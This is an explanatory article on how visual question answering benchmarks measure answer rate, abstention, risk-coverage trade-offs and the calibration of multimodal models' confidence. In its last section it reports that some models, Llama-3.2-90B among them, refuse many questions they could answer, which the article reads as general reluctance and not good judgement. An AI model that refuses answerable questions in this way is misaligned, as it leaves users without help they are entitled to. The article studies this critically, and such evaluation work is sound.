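# Measuring how often multimodal models answer visual questions, and how accurately

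## Visual questions, committed answers and abstentions

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer system receives an image and a question about it in everyday language, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this man crying?", and answers in words. Developers use such questions to test multimodal models, which are AI models that take in pictures as well as text. A test needs an image, a question, one or more reference answers, and a rule for scoring the model's response against them. Most tests report only accuracy.

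A model can reply "I can't tell" instead of answering, so its overall accuracy depends on both how often it answers and how often those answers are right. Early tests did little to separate these two rates because their designers expected an answer to every question.

### The task and its marking rule

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the open-ended form of the task in *VQA* and released a large dataset for it. They used 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and paid crowd workers to write three questions about each. Ten other workers answered each question with a brief phrase. The researchers collected ten answers because people disagree, and because "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right for the same question. About 89% of the answers were single words, so a script could mark a model's answers by exact match after converting all text to lower case, changing number words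 to digits, and removing punctuation and articles.

The rule gives partial credit according to how many of the ten annotators wrote the same answer as the model. If n of them did, then

credit = min(n / 3, 1).

According to a footnote, the script leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the rule to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. This keeps the model's score comparable with that of a human marked against nine others. If the model answers "tan" and three annotators wrote the same, all three remain in seven of the ten rounds, which earn a credit of 1. Only two remain in the other three rounds, which earn 2/3, so the average is 0.9. One match earns 0.3 and two earn 0.6. Full credit therefore takes four matches, as Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*.

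VQA v2, the second version of the dataset, kept this soft accuracy and the script that computed it. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built it because models could score well on the first version without using the images. On questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. For each question, they had workers pick a similar image with a different answer, then collected ten new answers for that image. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) still uses the three-match formula.

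*Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey of the field, points out that this scoring rule can give both "yes" and "no" full marks when annotators split. Always answering "yes" scores 71% on the yes/no questions, compared with the survey's benchmark of about 50% for a fair rule. Part of the excess reflects an imbalance in the answers, since Agrawal and colleagues found that nearly 59% of the yes/no answers in their data were "yes".

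### Why early benchmarks forced an answer

For the first dataset, Agrawal and colleagues told question writers to ask something that "any human can easily answer while looking at the scene". They told the people answering to give their best guess if they did not know, and to try even when the question made no sense. Answerers could click a button to say they were unsure, but the scoring used only the answers they typed.

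Models worked under a similar constraint. The main baseline always returned the answer it scored highest among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Annotators did sometimes express ignorance, writing "unknown" 1,532 times, "don't know" 1,085 times and "not sure" 873 times in a tally of roughly 2.5 million answers. The scoring script treated these like any other answer, giving credit only if annotators had typed them for the same question. It did not penalize wrong guesses, and it almost never gave credit for withholding an answer.

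VQA v2 made the filter stricter. Goyal and colleagues asked workers to choose only images for which the question made sense, so "What is the woman doing?" needed an image with a visible woman. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24 offered. This design was reasonable for testing whether models used the image at all, because unanswerable questions would have added noise. But it encouraged the habit of building models that always answer. In 2022 Whitehead and colleagues knew of no VQA model with a built-in way to abstain, apart from a few for non-standard versions of the task.

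### VizWiz and questions without answers

When people cannot see the picture they are asking about, it may not contain the answer. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes a phone application that let blind people take a photograph, speak a question and hear answers from paid workers online. Eleven blind people tried it and asked 82 questions. The photograph contained the answer to only 55 of these (67%); 17 photographs were too blurry and 9 too dark. The researchers judged the first reply correct in 71 of the 82 cases, counting an abstention as correct if the worker accurately explained why they could not answer.

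*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned the application's records into a dataset. Over four years, 11,045 users had asked 72,205 questions. The researchers removed questions whose askers had not agreed to share them and questions that might expose someone's identity, which left about 31,000. Many of these could not be answered from the photograph, for reasons the asker could not have noticed, such as a finger over the lens or a missing label. Typical examples are "Who is this mail for?" and "When is the expiration date?" The researchers kept such questions because they were part of the situation the dataset was meant to represent. The ten annotators per question could reply "unsuitable image" when the photograph was too poor, or "unanswerable" when it did not contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the annotators chose one of these replies.

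The change affects what a score means, because "unanswerable" is a reference answer in VizWiz and earns credit. The most accurate of the nine models that Gurari and colleagues tested scored 0.475. It scored 0.776 on "unanswerable" questions, which make up 34.6% of the dataset. These questions contributed about 0.27 to the total, so more than half of the model's accuracy came from correctly declining to answer. It scored only 0.294 on the largest group of answerable questions, those whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number. VizWiz and VQA v2 accuracies therefore measure different things, even though both are based on answers from ten annotators.

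### The terms, on one hundred questions

Suppose a model receives 100 questions about images. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, abstains on 15, and returns nothing usable for the other 5.

The 60 and the 20 together are its *committed answers*: responses that give a specific answer which someone can mark right or wrong. A hedge does not change this. One worker in Bigham and colleagues' trial, asked about an oven, replied "it looks like 425 degrees but the image is difficult to see". That is a committed answer. Another, asked the colour of a pillow, replied "I can't tell", which is an *abstention*, a response that withholds an answer for whatever reason. If 2 of the model's 15 abstentions appeal to a privacy rule, say because the question was who a person in the photograph is, those 2 are *policy refusals*. They are still abstentions, but they reveal nothing about whether the model could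 have answered. The 5 unusable outputs are *technical failures*: empty, truncated, blocked or unreadable text, in which the model neither answered nor decided not to. (Borderline responses need labelling rules, which come later.)

An *unanswerable question* is one whose answer nobody can determine from the evidence supplied. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions are unanswerable. The model abstains on 4 and gives a specific answer to the other 6, all of which count as wrong. The remaining 90 questions include 60 correct answers, 14 wrong ones, 11 abstentions and the 5 failures.

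| Term | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate (also coverage, attempt rate, responsiveness) | Committed answers ÷ all questions asked | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Accuracy on answered questions (also "correct given attempted") | Correct answers ÷ committed answers | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Risk | Wrong answers ÷ committed answers | 20/80 = 0.25 |
| Overall accuracy | Correct answers ÷ all questions asked | 60/100 = 0.60 |
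| Over-abstention rate | Abstentions on answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 11/90 ≈ 0.12 |
| Abstention recall | Abstentions on unanswerable questions ÷ unanswerable questions | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Operating point | Answer rate and accuracy on answered questions, under one fixed threshold or instruction | (0.80, 0.75) |

The alternative names come from different areas of research. "Coverage" and "risk" come from selective prediction, the study of systems that may decline to predict, and Whitehead and colleagues brought them into VQA. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by language models, uses "correct given attempted" when describing SimpleQA, OpenAI's text-only test of short factual questions.

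Overall accuracy is the product of two other rows in the table. Write N for all questions, A for committed answers and C for correct ones. Then

C/N = (A/N) × (C/A),

because A cancels. In words, overall accuracy equals answer rate times accuracy on answered questions, and here 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The identity holds whenever the model answers at least one question. It also survives soft marking, if C is the sum of the partial credits earned by committed answers. The same step gives the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer: answer rate times risk, or 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20.

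Suppose a second model answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its overall accuracy is also 0.60, but it gives 40 wrong answers, compared with the first model's 20. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which matters to someone who relies on the answers without being able to check them.

In *SimpleVQA*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put 2,025 short factual questions about images to 18 multimodal models and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's GPT-4o was correct on 47.2% and incorrect on 45.0%, so it answered 92.2% of the questions and got 51.2% of those right. Doubao-vision-pro-128k, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, was correct on 39.7% and incorrect on 39.5%, so it answered 79.2% and got 50.1% of those right. The two were about equally accurate when they answered, so most of the 7.5-point gap in overall accuracy comes from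 Doubao's lower answer rate. GPT-4o ranks higher on overall accuracy, but Doubao gave fewer wrong answers, and which ranking matters more depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user.

### Two reasons to abstain

A model can have good grounds to abstain either because the image doesn't contain the answer or because the model can't work it out from the image. If a photograph shows the back of a carton and the expiry date is on the front, a question about the date is unanswerable. A question about the species of a rare orchid is answerable if a botanist could identify it from the photograph, but a model that has never learned to recognise the flower can only guess.

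People also abstain for both reasons. For *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people were hired to answer 600 VizWiz questions. The original crowd workers had marked 370 of these as answerable, but the experts did not answer 61 of them, when the image had enough evidence but they were unfamiliar with the object in it. The experts also answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked unanswerable, often ones that a minority of the crowd workers had answered. An "unanswerable" label is therefore a judgement by particular people with limited time, and a more careful look can overturn it. An evaluator who treats the label as fact will sometimes penalise a model for correctly answering a question that the annotators thought was unanswerable.

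A benchmark can test for one reason for abstaining and miss the other. Cheng and colleagues required every SimpleVQA question to have a single undisputed answer and every image to give enough context to reach it. Since the evidence is supposed to be sufficient, abstentions on such a test come from ignorance, caution or policy. In the running example, a test of this kind would contain only the 90 answerable questions. It would record the 11 abstentions on those questions but miss the 6 invented answers to unanswerable ones, and abstention recall couldn't be calculated because the test would have no unanswerable questions.

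Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, took the opposite approach. They call a question answerable if the evidence unambiguously supports at least one answer, and unanswerable if no answer can be reliably determined, including when several are equally defensible. To make their benchmark, MM-AQA, they took answerable questions from existing tests and spoiled the evidence for about half, for example by masking part of an image or hiding a page of a document. Abstaining counts as correct only on the spoiled items. On intact items, they calculate accuracy by dividing correct answers by the total of correct, wrong and withheld answers, so "I don't know this flower" lowers accuracy as much as naming the wrong flower. MM-AQA therefore measures whether a model detects missing evidence, but gives no credit for abstaining when the evidence is present and the model lacks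 the knowledge to answer. Guessing instead of abstaining on an intact item can raise a model's accuracy but can't lower it.

Current work still focuses more on cases where evidence is missing. *Dr. No* (2026), a November paper on making models abstain by adjusting their internal features, uses two visual tests, UNK-VQA and MM-UPD. UNK-VQA alters questions or images so that they no longer match, and counts choosing an explicit "Unanswerable" option as correct. Part of MM-UPD removes the right answer from a multiple-choice list, so the image still contains enough information to answer the question, but none of the options is correct.

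An evaluator who includes both kinds of question can still lose the distinction when recording the responses. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), written for SimpleQA's text questions, a reply counts as "not attempted" if it is an "I don't know", a refusal, or too vague to contain a factual claim. A high count could come from a lack of knowledge, a privacy policy or evasive wording, and each would need a different remedy.

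## Why answering more questions can lower accuracy on the ones answered

Suppose a model skips the questions it is least sure of. If its developer makes it answer those too, it will get some right, but a larger share wrong than among the questions it already answered. Its accuracy on answered questions therefore falls, although its abilities have not changed. Researchers can use selective prediction to work out when this happens and measure it.

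### Answering function, confidence score and threshold

Whitehead and colleagues build a selective model from an answering function, a confidence score and a threshold. The answering function f gives an answer to every question. The confidence score g′ attaches a number to each answer, ideally high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. The threshold γ is the lowest score at which the user gets to see the answer. For an image and question x, the system returns

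f(x) if g′(x) ≥ γ, and an abstention if g′(x) < γ.

Lowering the threshold γ makes the system give more answers, starting with the highest-scoring ones it had held back. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) argues that building in a fixed yes-or-no decision instead is too rigid, because nobody knows in advance how much risk a user will accept.

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (2025) covers three sources for the score that need no extra training: the probability the model gives to the words of its own answer, the agreement between several answers to the same question, and the confidence the model states when asked. Researchers often call the probability "softmax confidence", after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities. Comparing repeated answers captures meaning better but takes more computation. In *Selectively Answering Visual Questions*, Eisenschlos, Maina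 and colleagues (2024) compared probability-based and sampling-based scores on two visual benchmarks and found that neither was clearly better. Developers can also train a *selector*, a smaller model that predicts whether each answer is right.

### Ten questions in order of confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from most to least confident. Each row shows the results when the confidence threshold is just low enough to include that answer and all those above it.

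| Answers released | Confidence of the latest | Latest answer | Accuracy on answered questions | Risk | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.91 | right | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.88 | wrong | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.72 | right | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
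| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the model answers three of the ten questions and gets them all right. With a threshold of zero, it answers all ten at 60% accuracy. As the threshold drops, each added right answer raises accuracy on answered questions and each wrong one lowers it, while overall accuracy, the share of all ten questions answered correctly, only rises or stays level.

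Nobody knows beforehand whether the next answer will be right, so the useful rule is about expected values. Say the model has released A answers, C of them right, and the next one has a probability p of being right. Expected accuracy on answered questions becomes (C + p)/(A + 1), and the change is

(C + p)/(A + 1) − C/A = (p − C/A)/(A + 1).

The denominator is positive, so accuracy on answered questions is expected to fall exactly when p is below the current average, C/A. Expected overall accuracy increases by p/N, from C/N to (C + p)/N, where N is the number of questions asked. It never falls, because p is a probability and can't be negative.

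After six answers in the example, the average accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. If the model gives a seventh answer with a 70% chance of being right, expected accuracy on answered questions falls to 5.7/7, or 0.81, while expected overall accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.57. An answer can therefore be more than twice as likely to be right as wrong and still lower accuracy on answered questions. Whether the model should give it depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the user, which the drop in accuracy does not measure.

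### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is another name for the answer rate. Plotting risk against coverage for each row of the table gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve shows *coverage at a fixed risk*, the largest share of questions the model can answer without exceeding the error rate a user will tolerate. In the example, it is 30% at a 10% risk, 60% at 20% and 80% at 25%.

Coverage at 20% risk depends on a convention. Risk rises to 25% at the fourth answer, which exceeds the limit, then falls back within it at the fifth and sixth. Whitehead and colleagues take the maximum coverage that meets the limit, which gives 60%. Stopping the first time risk exceeds the limit would give 30%. The difference matters most on small test sets, where a single answer can change the risk a lot.

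To compare whole curves, researchers often use the area under them, where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) treats this area as the average of the risks at coverage 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, which estimates the risk at a randomly chosen coverage. For the ten rows above, that average is 0.189. Joining the ten points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives 0.169, so published areas are comparable only if researchers calculated them the same way.

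The average also gives heavy weight to confident errors. An error in first place raises the risk in all ten rows, by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and adds 0.293 to the area. That is about 29 times as much as an error in last place, which adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. Instead of risk, they average the share of all questions that end in a released wrong answer, which is answer rate times risk. An error in first place then counts ten times as much as one in last place, and the example scores 0.14. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six classification datasets, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five.

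A model that decides in words whether to answer has no threshold to adjust, so an ordinary test shows only one operating point. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), an October paper on text-only models, handles this by matching coverage. It measures the coverage of a model trained to abstain, sets the other system's threshold to give the same coverage, and then compares their risks.

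The same idea changes how to read the SimpleVQA results from the previous section. Doubao gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o, but it also answered fewer questions. Randomly discarding GPT-4o's answers until its coverage matched Doubao's 79.2% would leave its accuracy on the rest at about 51.2%. Wrong answers would then make up about 38.7% of all questions, compared with Doubao's 39.5%, so GPT-4o does slightly better at equal coverage even without a confidence score to choose which answers to drop.

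### Perfect, useful and uninformative confidence

The curve depends on how often the model is right and on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Reordering the same ten answers shows the effect of confidence alone. If confidence separates them perfectly, all six right answers come first. If confidence is uninformative, the ten answers are in random order, so each has a 60% chance of being right whatever its score.

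| | Perfect | Useful (the table above) | Uninformative, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 60% coverage | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Overall accuracy at 60% coverage | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Area under the curve (mean of risks) | 0.113 | 0.189 | 0.400 |

If the model's confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, it can withhold the four wrong answers without losing any right ones. If its confidence is uninformative, withholding four answers removes an average of 2.4 right ones and 1.6 wrong ones. Accuracy over all questions then drops from 0.60 to 0.36, while accuracy on the remaining answers stays at 0.60 on average. Abstaining still reduces the number of wrong answers, but on average no more than withholding four answers at random would.

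Only the order of the scores affects the curve. If a developer halved every score in the example, the scores would no longer work as probabilities, but the same answers would come first and the curve would not change. Whitehead and colleagues therefore did not test temperature scaling, a popular method that brings confidence scores closer to actual accuracy without reordering them. The values of the scores matter when someone has to choose a threshold in advance.

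### Coverage at low risk in 2022

Whitehead and colleagues tested how far four VQA v2 models of the time (Pythia, ViLBERT, VisualBERT and CLIP-ViL) were from perfect confidence. They split the dataset's 214,000 validation questions into about 86,000 for checking the models and training selectors, 22,000 for checking the selectors, and 106,000 for the final test. The "best possible" row below is for a system that ranks CLIP-ViL's answers perfectly.

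| Model and confidence score | Accuracy (%) | Coverage at 1% risk | At 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT, softmax | 67.51 | 7.49 | 28.56 | 46.67 | 77.40 |
| CLIP-ViL, softmax | 70.01 | 6.83 | 34.08 | 54.00 | 82.30 |
| CLIP-ViL, trained selector | 70.01 | 15.66 | 37.92 | 55.81 | 82.74 |
| CLIP-ViL, best possible | 70.01 | 65.71 | 71.86 | 77.79 | 87.51 |

CLIP-ViL answered about 70% of questions correctly, but when at most 1% of its answers were allowed to be wrong, it could answer only 6.83% of the questions. The selector raised this to 15.66%, still 50 percentage points below the best possible. When 20% of answers were allowed to be wrong, the selector made almost no difference.

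Low risk is hard to achieve because the number of right answers needed to offset each wrong one rises steeply. At 20% risk, a model needs four. At 1%, it needs 99, so a few confident mistakes near the top of the ranking can keep it from answering thousands of questions it would get right. This is also how ViLBERT could answer slightly more questions than CLIP-ViL at 1% risk, despite being 2.5 points less accurate overall. At 5% risk and above, CLIP-ViL answered many more, so which model is more reliable depends on the risk allowed.

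Such small coverages are also unstable. The 6.83% is an average over ten training runs, while *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) reported 4.97% for a single run of a nearly identical setup. ViLBERT's figure comes from one run, so its 0.66-point lead at 1% risk is weak evidence about how those two models compare. Later work better supports the general point that accuracy does not determine how models rank at low risk.

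Even the best possible coverage at 1% risk, 65.71%, is below the model's accuracy of 70.01%. If every answer were scored as either right or wrong, a model that ranked its answers perfectly could reach coverage of 70.01/0.99, or 70.7%. But VQA v2 gives partial credit, so an answer that earns 0.6 adds 0.4 of an error, and a system limited to 1% risk must leave out most such answers.

Softmax confidence did badly partly because these models chose from a fixed list of answers. If "sunny", "nice" and "clear" all describe the weather in a photograph, the model may split its probability between them and end up with a low score for a right answer. The selector could learn around this. It was a small two-layer network that received the answering model's internal representations of the image, the question, the two combined, and the answer. A version that received only the question reached 0.02% coverage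 at 1% risk, and an image-only version reached none, so judging an answer seems to require both. (Whitehead and colleagues ran these comparisons on the smaller validation split.)

In another test, the selector's training questions were used as extra training data for CLIP-ViL itself. This raised accuracy from 69.70% to 70.52%, and coverage at 1% risk from 3.32% to 6.57%. Using the questions to train a selector instead left accuracy unchanged but raised coverage to 12.92%, so for a user who needs very few errors, better confidence estimates helped more than slightly more accurate answers.

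Wrong labels could in principle account for some of the errors at such low risk. Whitehead and colleagues tuned the systems to put avoiding errors above almost everything else, then checked by hand the answers that earned no credit. They judged that the marking was right for about 93% of them.

### Newer models and video

Newer models answer far more questions at low risk, but gaps in confidence still matter. In *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) tested two open models on VQA v2. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to fit it on smaller devices. They quantized the models with HQQ, which rounds the weights without using any data, and MBQ, which uses 128 sample inputs to decide how to round.

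| Model and precision | Accuracy (%) | Coverage at 1% risk, softmax | Coverage at 1% risk, selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16-bit | 83.0 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit MBQ | 82.5 | 41.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3-bit MBQ | 81.2 | 37.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 3-bit HQQ | 80.1 | 21.2 | 37.1 |
| Idefics3-8B, 16-bit | 79.3 | 23.6 | 36.3 |
| Idefics3-8B, 4-bit MBQ | 78.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
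| Idefics3-8B, 3-bit HQQ | 64.0 | 0.1 | 7.0 |

Kurz and colleagues describe the loss of reliability as proportional to the loss of accuracy, which fits the 4-bit results better than the 3-bit ones. Qwen2-VL with 3-bit HQQ lost 2.9 points of accuracy and half its coverage at 1% risk. The two 3-bit versions of Qwen2-VL differ by 1.1 points in accuracy but by 16.5 points in coverage. The 16-bit Idefics3 was less accurate than the 3-bit HQQ version of Qwen2-VL but answered more questions at 1% risk, much as ViLBERT answered more than the more accurate CLIP-ViL. The selector recovered most of what Qwen2-VL had lost, which suggests that the rounding had damaged its confidence estimates more than its answers.

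A video experiment shows the trade-off with a much simpler score, the model's reported confidence in its answer. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model received up to 18 frames from each video and returned a choice and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ortiz then raised the confidence threshold in steps. The numbers of right and wrong answers below are calculated from the reported risks and totals.

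| Threshold | Answers | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 226 | 70 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.54 | 292 | 226 | 66 | 97.3% | 22.6% | 75.3% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 173 | 18 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 57.7% |
| 0.83 | 189 | 172 | 17 | 63.0% | 9.0% | 57.3% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 51 | 1 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

The table, read from the bottom up, illustrates the rule for one more answer with real data. Lowering the threshold from 0.71 to 0.54 added 101 answers, 53 right and 48 wrong. Their accuracy was 52%, far below the 91% for the answers already given, so accuracy on answered questions fell to 77%. But overall accuracy rose by almost 18 points. Lowering the threshold from 0.54 to zero added four more answers, all wrong.

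At a threshold of zero, coverage is 98.7% rather than 100% because Ortiz counts unreadable outputs as abstentions. Three of the four missing answers were technical failures. The risk at the strictest threshold is based on one error in 52 answers, so a second error would have doubled it.

The stated confidences were also mostly a few round values, such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so thresholds of 0.71 and 0.83 gave almost the same result, and coverage then fell from 63.0% to 17.3% in one step. That drop came from 137 answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or barely above it. A user who wanted a 5% risk could not have released some of these answers and held back the rest.

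### Thresholds on new data

Coverage at a fixed risk slightly overstates a system's performance, because researchers find the best threshold using the test's correct answers. In practice, a developer must choose the threshold on earlier data, which works well if the new questions resemble the old ones. When Whitehead and colleagues chose thresholds for VisualBERT on one part of VQA v2 and applied them to another, the risk differed from its target by at most 0.26 percentage points. But at a 1% target, the selector's risk was 0.22 points too high, or about a fifth more errors than intended.

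New kinds of question may be harder, so that even the ideal threshold allows fewer answers. A given score may also no longer correspond to the same chance of being right, so that the old threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose answers above a threshold are wrong 1% of the time on familiar questions, which is the target, and 20% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If a tenth of the released answers are to unfamiliar questions, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, almost three times the target.

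*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) reports this second problem for text questions. Softmax confidence worked well on the kind of data the models had trained on but was too high on other kinds, so the models abstained too little there. Dancette and colleagues found something similar for images when they mixed VQA v2 with AdVQA, a set of questions that people wrote to defeat VQA models. When 10% of the questions came from AdVQA, the accuracy of OFA-Large, the strongest model they tested, fell from 77.79% to 74.79%. Its coverage at 1% risk with softmax confidence fell from 16.31% to 1.30%, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight.

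A better selector reduced the drop in coverage. Dancette and colleagues divided the training data into ten parts, trained a model on each combination of nine, and had each model answer the questions in the remaining part. From these results, the selector learned which questions were hard for a model that had not trained on them. It raised OFA-Large's coverage at 1% risk to 32.92% on VQA v2 alone and 25.38% on the mixture. They also found that models with better results on familiar data lost more effective reliability, a score that penalizes wrong answers, when they reused a threshold from that data.

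A reused threshold can also be too strict. Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them unchanged to five others, using answers from OpenAI's o3. A right answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost two, and an abstention scored zero. On HR-Bench-8k, a set of questions about very detailed images, the threshold withheld so many correct answers that their best selector scored only 17.9 points per 100 questions. o3 was right on 82% of these questions, so releasing every answer would have scored 82 − 2 × 18 = 46 points.

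Ortiz's experiment had more mixed results. When Gemini received only 6 frames of each video, its risk at the 0.71 threshold was almost unchanged at 9.3%, so the threshold still limited errors, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. Ortiz nonetheless concludes that confidence did not follow the evidence, because the number of frames fell by two thirds while average stated confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. This conclusion seems too strong. Risk with no effective threshold rose by just 3.8 points, so the missing frames often did not matter, and the 2.8-point drop in confidence is roughly in proportion.

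His test with token probabilities supports the conclusion better. When Gemini saw only the first half of each video, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability of its chosen option fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. A threshold on that probability would have let through many of the new mistakes.

### Stated confidence between 90% and 100%

Outside users cannot see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so evaluators have to ask the models to state their confidence. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) did this in *WorldVQA*, using a benchmark of 3,500 questions about the name of something in a picture, such as a bird or a landmark. They asked each model for its best guess and a confidence from 0 to 100%. Most models gave a confidence between 90% and 100% for most of their answers. Google's Gemini-3-pro gave at least 95% in over 85% of cases.

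A confidence threshold can do little with scores like these. Gemini-3-pro got 47.4% of the questions right in the main WorldVQA test. If its accuracy was similar when it also had to state a confidence, then at most 47.4/85, or 56%, of the answers with a stated confidence of 95% or more were right. That upper limit assumes that every right answer was among this 85% of answers. Releasing only these answers would therefore leave a risk of at least 44%. A higher threshold would help only if, within the 95–100% range, answers with higher stated confidence were more likely to be right.

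Zhou and colleagues summarise each model's results with two numbers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, and is ideally 0. The slope measures how much accuracy rises with confidence, and is ideally 1.

| Model | Calibration error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.3% | 0.396 |
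| Gemini-3-pro | 44.0% | 0.541 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 64.8% | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 69.0% | 0.252 |

Kimi K2.5 has the best figures on both measures, though its developer, Moonshot AI, also built the benchmark. The spread of a model's confidence scores matters more than either figure when choosing a threshold. A model that always said 99% when right and 98% when wrong would have a large calibration error on these questions but still rank its answers perfectly. GPT-5.1 was the only model compared that made substantial use of low confidence scores, so it offers more thresholds to choose from. Its low slope suggests that raising the threshold would improve accuracy less than its stated confidence implies.

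Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that even an accurate model can have no coverage at a low risk limit. Gemini-3-Pro answered 81.4% of the AdVQA questions correctly, but when they prompted a model to rate each answer from 0 to 100, coverage at 10% risk was 0.0%. Average coverage over seven risk limits from 1% to 30% was 42.9%, or three sevenths. The model's error rate was 18.6%, so it could answer every question under the three loosest limits (20%, 25% and 30%) but almost none under the other four.

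The trained selectors did much better on the same questions. A selector given only Gemini's written reasoning reached 15.0% coverage at 10% risk. When Gemini also had to zoom in and return the parts of the image it had used, the same kind of selector reached 32.5%, while accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. SIEVES, which also scores whether those image parts are relevant and support the answer, reached 33.3%. Almost all the improvement on AdVQA therefore came from giving the selector image parts it could check.

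## Choosing the questions: answerable, unanswerable and missing-image tests

A threshold or a selector changes which answers a model gives, but whether the model should abstain depends on the question. A test with only answerable questions, such as SimpleVQA, can measure over-abstention but not abstention recall, so a model that never abstains gets a perfect over-abstention rate of zero, and no other measure penalizes it for never abstaining.

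### Unanswerable questions only

At the other extreme, some benchmarks contain only questions that cannot be answered from the image. For *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) had several AI models write questions about photographs and AI-generated pictures, then filtered the questions down to 12,158, covering 2,334 images.

| Type | Questions | What makes it unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependent | 3,122 | It needs information from outside the image, such as why elephants have gathered by the water |
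| False premises | 2,623 | It assumes something the image contradicts, such as a blizzard in a scene without snow |
| Subjective or philosophical | 3,983 | It asks for an opinion or a value judgement |
| Vague description | 2,430 | It refers to something unclear, such as "the thing" |

The main measure is the refusal rate, which here means abstention recall. It averaged 21.3% over 28 models, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B-Preview to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B. These figures are low partly because of how the questions were filtered. The researchers first tested the candidate questions on five strong models, including these two, and kept only those that at least three of the five tried to answer, so the five models' average refusal rate on the kept questions could not have exceeded 40% at that stage. The benchmark can compare models on questions that most of these five tried to answer, but it doesn't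 estimate how often models abstain on unanswerable questions in general.

Some of the questions are subjective, such as one asking whether a scene "evokes a sense of the interconnectedness of all living beings". Most models refused fewer than 5% of these questions. Zhu and colleagues consider this a systemic shortcoming because nothing in the image determines the answer, so a model that presents an opinion as an answer goes beyond the evidence. But someone who asks such a question probably wants an interpretation, and a model that offers one as an interpretation doesn't mislead them. Its reply also isn't a committed answer, because no one can mark it right or wrong.

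Models deserve criticism for stating a contested moral view as fact, but they can avoid doing so without refusing to answer. The two models that refused more than 30% of the subjective questions, Llama-3.2-90B and Phi-3.5-Vision, also had the highest refusal rates overall. Llama's responses scored lowest for helpfulness, and its refusals scored lowest for the quality of their reasons. These results look more like general reluctance to answer than good judgement about opinions. Subjective questions also make up a third of MoHoBench, so a model that refused 5% of them and all the other questions would score only 69%. Evaluators who use the benchmark should therefore report results for subjective questions separately.

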